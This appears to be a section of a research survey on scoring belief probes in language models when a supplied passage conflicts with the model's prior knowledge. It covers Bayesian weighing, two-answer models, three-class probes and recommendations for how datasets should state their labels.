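How much the model should learn from a passage depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how reliable the source is. Suppose a biography says that a chemist was born in Lyon. Call the claim X. If X is true, a biography of this kind says so with probability 0.9, and if X is false, it says so with probability 0.01. For a reader who gave X a probability of 0.05 beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

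P(X | passage says X) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

For a reader who gave X a probability of 0.001, perhaps because they had good reason to think that the chemist came from Lille, it gives

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08

The passage label of X is "true" in both cases. The reader with the weaker opinion moves from "probably not" to "probably". The other reader's estimate rises about eighty-fold, but they still think X is false. With these figures, the answer changes for any prior above 1 in 91 (about 1.1%). So an honest report about the world can change because the model has read a passage, and it can differ from both the passage label and the prior belief.

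The Brier score penalizes each report by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that paying people by this score encourages them to state their real probabilities. The table gives the average penalty over many passages of this kind for a method that states the weighed belief, the prior belief or the passage label.

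| Prior belief | Belief after reading | Penalty for the weighed belief | Penalty for the prior belief | Penalty for the passage label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.144 | 0.746 | 0.174 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.917 |

The weighed belief has the lowest penalty in both rows. The penalty for following the passage is small when the reader had only a weak opinion, and the penalty for ignoring it is small when the reader was nearly certain.

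This answer differs from the passage label in what counts as the evidence. In the standard Bayesian account that Herrmann and Levinstein summarise, a person who learns E should adopt the probabilities they previously held conditional on E. A reader of the biography learns that it gives Lyon as the chemist's birthplace, not that the chemist was born there. Conditioning on the biography's statement gives X a probability of 0.83 or 0.08, while conditioning on the chemist's birth in Lyon gives 1, which amounts to following the passage.

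In practice, this answer can't supply labels for scoring a method, because nobody knows which values should replace 0.9 and 0.01 for a given passage, and they depend on the test itself. Suppose an experimenter reverses the answer to a yes/no question in half of the passages. A passage that supports "Yes" is then equally likely whichever answer is true, so a reader who knew this should ignore it. If the experimenter instead replaces the birthplace in half of the biographies with one of 100 other cities, a biography names Lyon with probability 0.5 if that is correct and 0.005 if it isn't. The biography is then strong evidence, even though half of the passages are still false. A model can't normally tell which kind of test it is in, and if every passage in a test is false, a sensible reader will be marked wrong each time a passage persuades them.

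A researcher can still test for weighing without a key, by checking how the output changes. On the log-odds scale, which is the scale of a linear probe's output before the sigmoid, evidence of a given strength adds the same amount whatever the prior. Here the amount is ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5:

−2.9 + 4.5 = 1.6 (from 0.05 to 0.83)

−6.9 + 4.5 = −2.4 (from 0.001 to 0.08)

An experimenter could take many statements, plot the probe's output with a passage against its output without one, and fit a line. A probe that reads weighed belief should give a slope of about 1, with the whole line raised by the strength of the evidence. A probe that follows the passage should give a slope near 0, because its output is the same for every statement in the passage. A probe that reads prior belief should give a slope of 1 and no rise. Changing the source from an encyclopedia to an anonymous forum post should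 lower the line only for the probe that reads weighed belief.

The scale of the probe's scores is a weakness of this test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) that putting a probe's score through a sigmoid does not make it a calibrated probability. The height of the line would therefore be hard to interpret, but a slope near 0 would still look quite different from a slope near 1.

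### Both labels, reported separately

A method could avoid the choice by giving two outputs. Aharoni and colleagues trained a question-answering model to answer each question twice, once from the supplied text (the "contextual" answer) and once from what it has memorised (the "parametric" answer). They made the training examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with Wikipedia passages. The table shows the examples for a question asking which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

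| Supplied text | Contextual answer | Parametric answer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| original passage | Ukraine | Ukraine | 85,540 |
| passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine | 30,653 |
| none | unanswerable | Ukraine | 85,540 |
| unrelated passage | unanswerable | Ukraine | 85,540 |

The altered passages are conflict items. The target for the parametric answer is always the original answer, whether or not the model had memorised it before this training. T5 with 11 billion parameters gave the following results, in per cent, on 1,365 test questions.

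| Supplied text | Contextual answer correct | Parametric answer correct | Both answers identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| original passage | 78.1 | 74.9 | 93.6 |
| altered passage | 84.9 | 44.7 | 18.5 |
| none | 100 | 31.1 | 0 |
| unrelated passage | 99.5 | 30.2 | 0.3 |

A model trained to give one answer from original passages was right about only 66.8% of the altered ones. Another single-answer model, trained on the same mixture of examples as the two-answer model, scored 85.0%, so asking for two answers did not cause the improvement. Separating the answers therefore barely reduced accuracy about the text.

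Every kind of training example was necessary for this model to answer separately from the passage and from memory. When training left out the altered passages, the two answers were identical on 99.7% of the altered test items. When training included altered passages but no empty or unrelated ones, the answers were still identical on 92.5% of those test items, even with over 30,000 labelled conflict items in the training data.

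The parametric answer is harder to interpret. If it came only from memory, its accuracy would be the same whatever text the model was given, but it was 31.1% with no text and 74.9% with the original passage, so the model must often have copied the answer from the passage. Copying is a fault if the aim is to recover the model's prior belief, but not if the aim is to be right about the world, because the original passage was accurate. Accuracy with altered passages was 44.7%, also higher than with no text, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model uses hints in the rest of the passage. For example, a passage that names the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the moon still describes a moon landing, and the model's parametric answer was Neil Armstrong.

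Much of this memory came from the fine-tuning. On questions whose answers never appeared in the training set, parametric accuracy was 7.4% with no text and 12.7% with an altered passage.

The model sometimes repeated the answer for one slot in the other. When a passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers. When another passage put Ben Savage in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model gave Johnny Depp as both. Its contextual answers were more accurate on altered passages than on original ones, so it may also have learned to detect edited text. Aharoni and colleagues think the replaced names may make the text slightly unnatural. Their editing method works only when the answer is a name, so it does not cover the yes/no questions that truth probes usually use.

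T5 is an old model, and a newer one would have memorized many more of the answers. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses more carefully matched documents, but neither experiment reads the two answers from activations.

If one probe classes "the chemist was born in Lyon" as true and another classes it as false, the user still has to choose which to act on, but may know things about the passage that the model doesn't, such as who wrote it. Given a prior belief of 0.05 and a passage that says X, a user who trusts the source as much as in the example above can calculate 0.83, and one who knows that the source is a forgery can stay at 0.05. A user given only the 0.83 can't make this adjustment, because the same number could also come from a prior of 0.5 and a passage that is less than five times as likely if X is true as if it is false. Disagreement between the outputs is also a sign that someone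 should check the passage.

So two outputs are better than one wherever researchers can get them. But DisentQA warns that the output labelled "memory" may partly reflect the passage, which an experimenter can detect by comparing that output's accuracy with and without the passage.

### Statements with no world label

If a method reports world truth as a second output, it is unclear what that output should be when there are no real-world facts about the subject. A probe with only two classes has to label "the keeper owned a dog" true or false even though the lighthouse keeper is invented.

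Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. A statement is true for the model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both fall short. Their examples of "neither" use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Other statements are about real cities, medicines and word meanings.

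The method trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two, and then converts their scores into three probabilities. It reads every token of a statement instead of only the last, because the researchers doubt that the last token always carries the information. It can also output a set of classes instead of a single class. Each set is built to contain the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, and a set with two classes indicates uncertainty.

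Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the usual two-class probes often confidently classified statements about invented places as "true" or "false", even when they could abstain. The three-class probe did better, including on subjects outside its training data. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so no single line through the activations ran from falsehood to truth.

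If a two-class probe gives "the keeper owned a dog" a low probability of being true, the score may mean that the statement is false or that it has no support, and readers can't tell which without a third class.

However, a statement that a model should class as "neither" in this sense can still have a world label. A real but very obscure village has a location, so a statement about its location has a world label, but a model that was not trained on any text about the village should class the statement as neither. That output is right for Christiano and colleagues' aim, since the model has no knowledge to elicit. Scoring by the world label would count it as an error.

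Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested single statements and say they did not explore varying contexts. A natural next experiment would be to put a passage about Staakess, a city in Marbate, before the statement. The model has no prior knowledge of Staakess, so a probe that tracks prior belief should stay at "neither", while one that tracks the passage should move to "true". In one respect, this would be a cleaner test than an altered biography, because there are no real facts about Staakess that could affect the result.

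### Whether a probe that follows the passage reads belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each one to varying degrees. The requirements can be applied to a probe that outputs "true" for "Curie was born in Paris" when the sentence follows the altered biography, although the requirements don't mention passages.

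To meet the accuracy requirement, the representation must be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, given its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into terrible ones. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, explain why a model succeeds. By this standard, the probe fails on Curie, whose birthplace the model knows. It might pass on an obscure chemist, because the model knows little about the chemist.

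Coherence doesn't count against it, for the reasons given earlier. Herrmann and Levinstein list "sentence is true at world w", for some possible world w, among the properties that satisfy coherence without being belief.

Uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects, and a direction that reverses for some subjects counts as a different decoding. Judged by world labels, the conversation about chakras appears to be a clear violation, because the readings reversed on chakras but not on general facts. If the model instead represents what the current speaker would assert, as the role-play explanation holds, nothing reversed and the same decoding worked throughout. Uniformity therefore cannot be used to choose between the labels, because one has to choose a label before measuring it.

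The last requirement, use, is the most promising. It is met when the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose what to take out into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the model was using that representation as a belief.

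An experimenter could adapt this to conflict items by giving the model the altered biography and prompting it, in separate tasks, to summarize the biography and to say which city to visit to see the house where Curie was born. The experimenter would then push the activations for "Curie was born in Paris" towards "false". If only the summary changes, the direction represents what the biography says. If the travel advice changes too, the model is using the claim as a fact about the world.

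Until someone runs a test of this kind, it is safer to say that a probe which follows the passage reads something like a belief about the passage, namely that the passage places Curie's birth in Paris. That belief is true, but it is different from the belief that she was born there. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change as it reads, although they suggest that some should perhaps remain stable when new information arrives. A belief about where Curie was born would be a reasonable candidate, but a belief about the birthplace of a chemist the model has little information about would not.

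### What a dataset has to state

Each label is right for some purpose, so a score is interpretable only if the dataset's creators state which purpose they had. The easiest place to state it is in the wording of the question. For the altered biography, small changes in that wording change the correct answer.

| Question | What it asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| According to this biography, was Curie born in Paris? | passage label | yes |
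| This biography may contain errors. Was Curie in fact born in Paris? | world label | no |
| Given this biography and everything else you know, how likely is it that Curie was born in Paris? | weighed belief | a probability |
| Was Curie born in Paris? | not specified | depends on the answer key |

Most datasets in the earlier sections use something like the bottom row. The experiments on prompts showed that a probe won't necessarily follow better wording, but without such wording nobody can say that the probe was wrong.

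Researchers should also name the label they scored and explain how they filled in missing labels, since entering "false" for a missing label can create conflict items where there is no contradiction. They should report the share of conflict items in the test and how many of those the model answers correctly without a passage.

Finally, papers should report accuracy on the conflict items under both labels. The two accuracies sum to 100% for a probe with two outputs, but not for one that can also answer "neither" or abstain. Suppose a three-class probe matches the passage label on 90 of 200 conflict items, matches the world label on 70, and answers "neither" on 40. Its accuracy is 45% under the passage label and 35% under the world label. A reader who saw only the 45% might subtract it from 100%, get a world accuracy of 55%, and wrongly conclude that the probe favours the world label.
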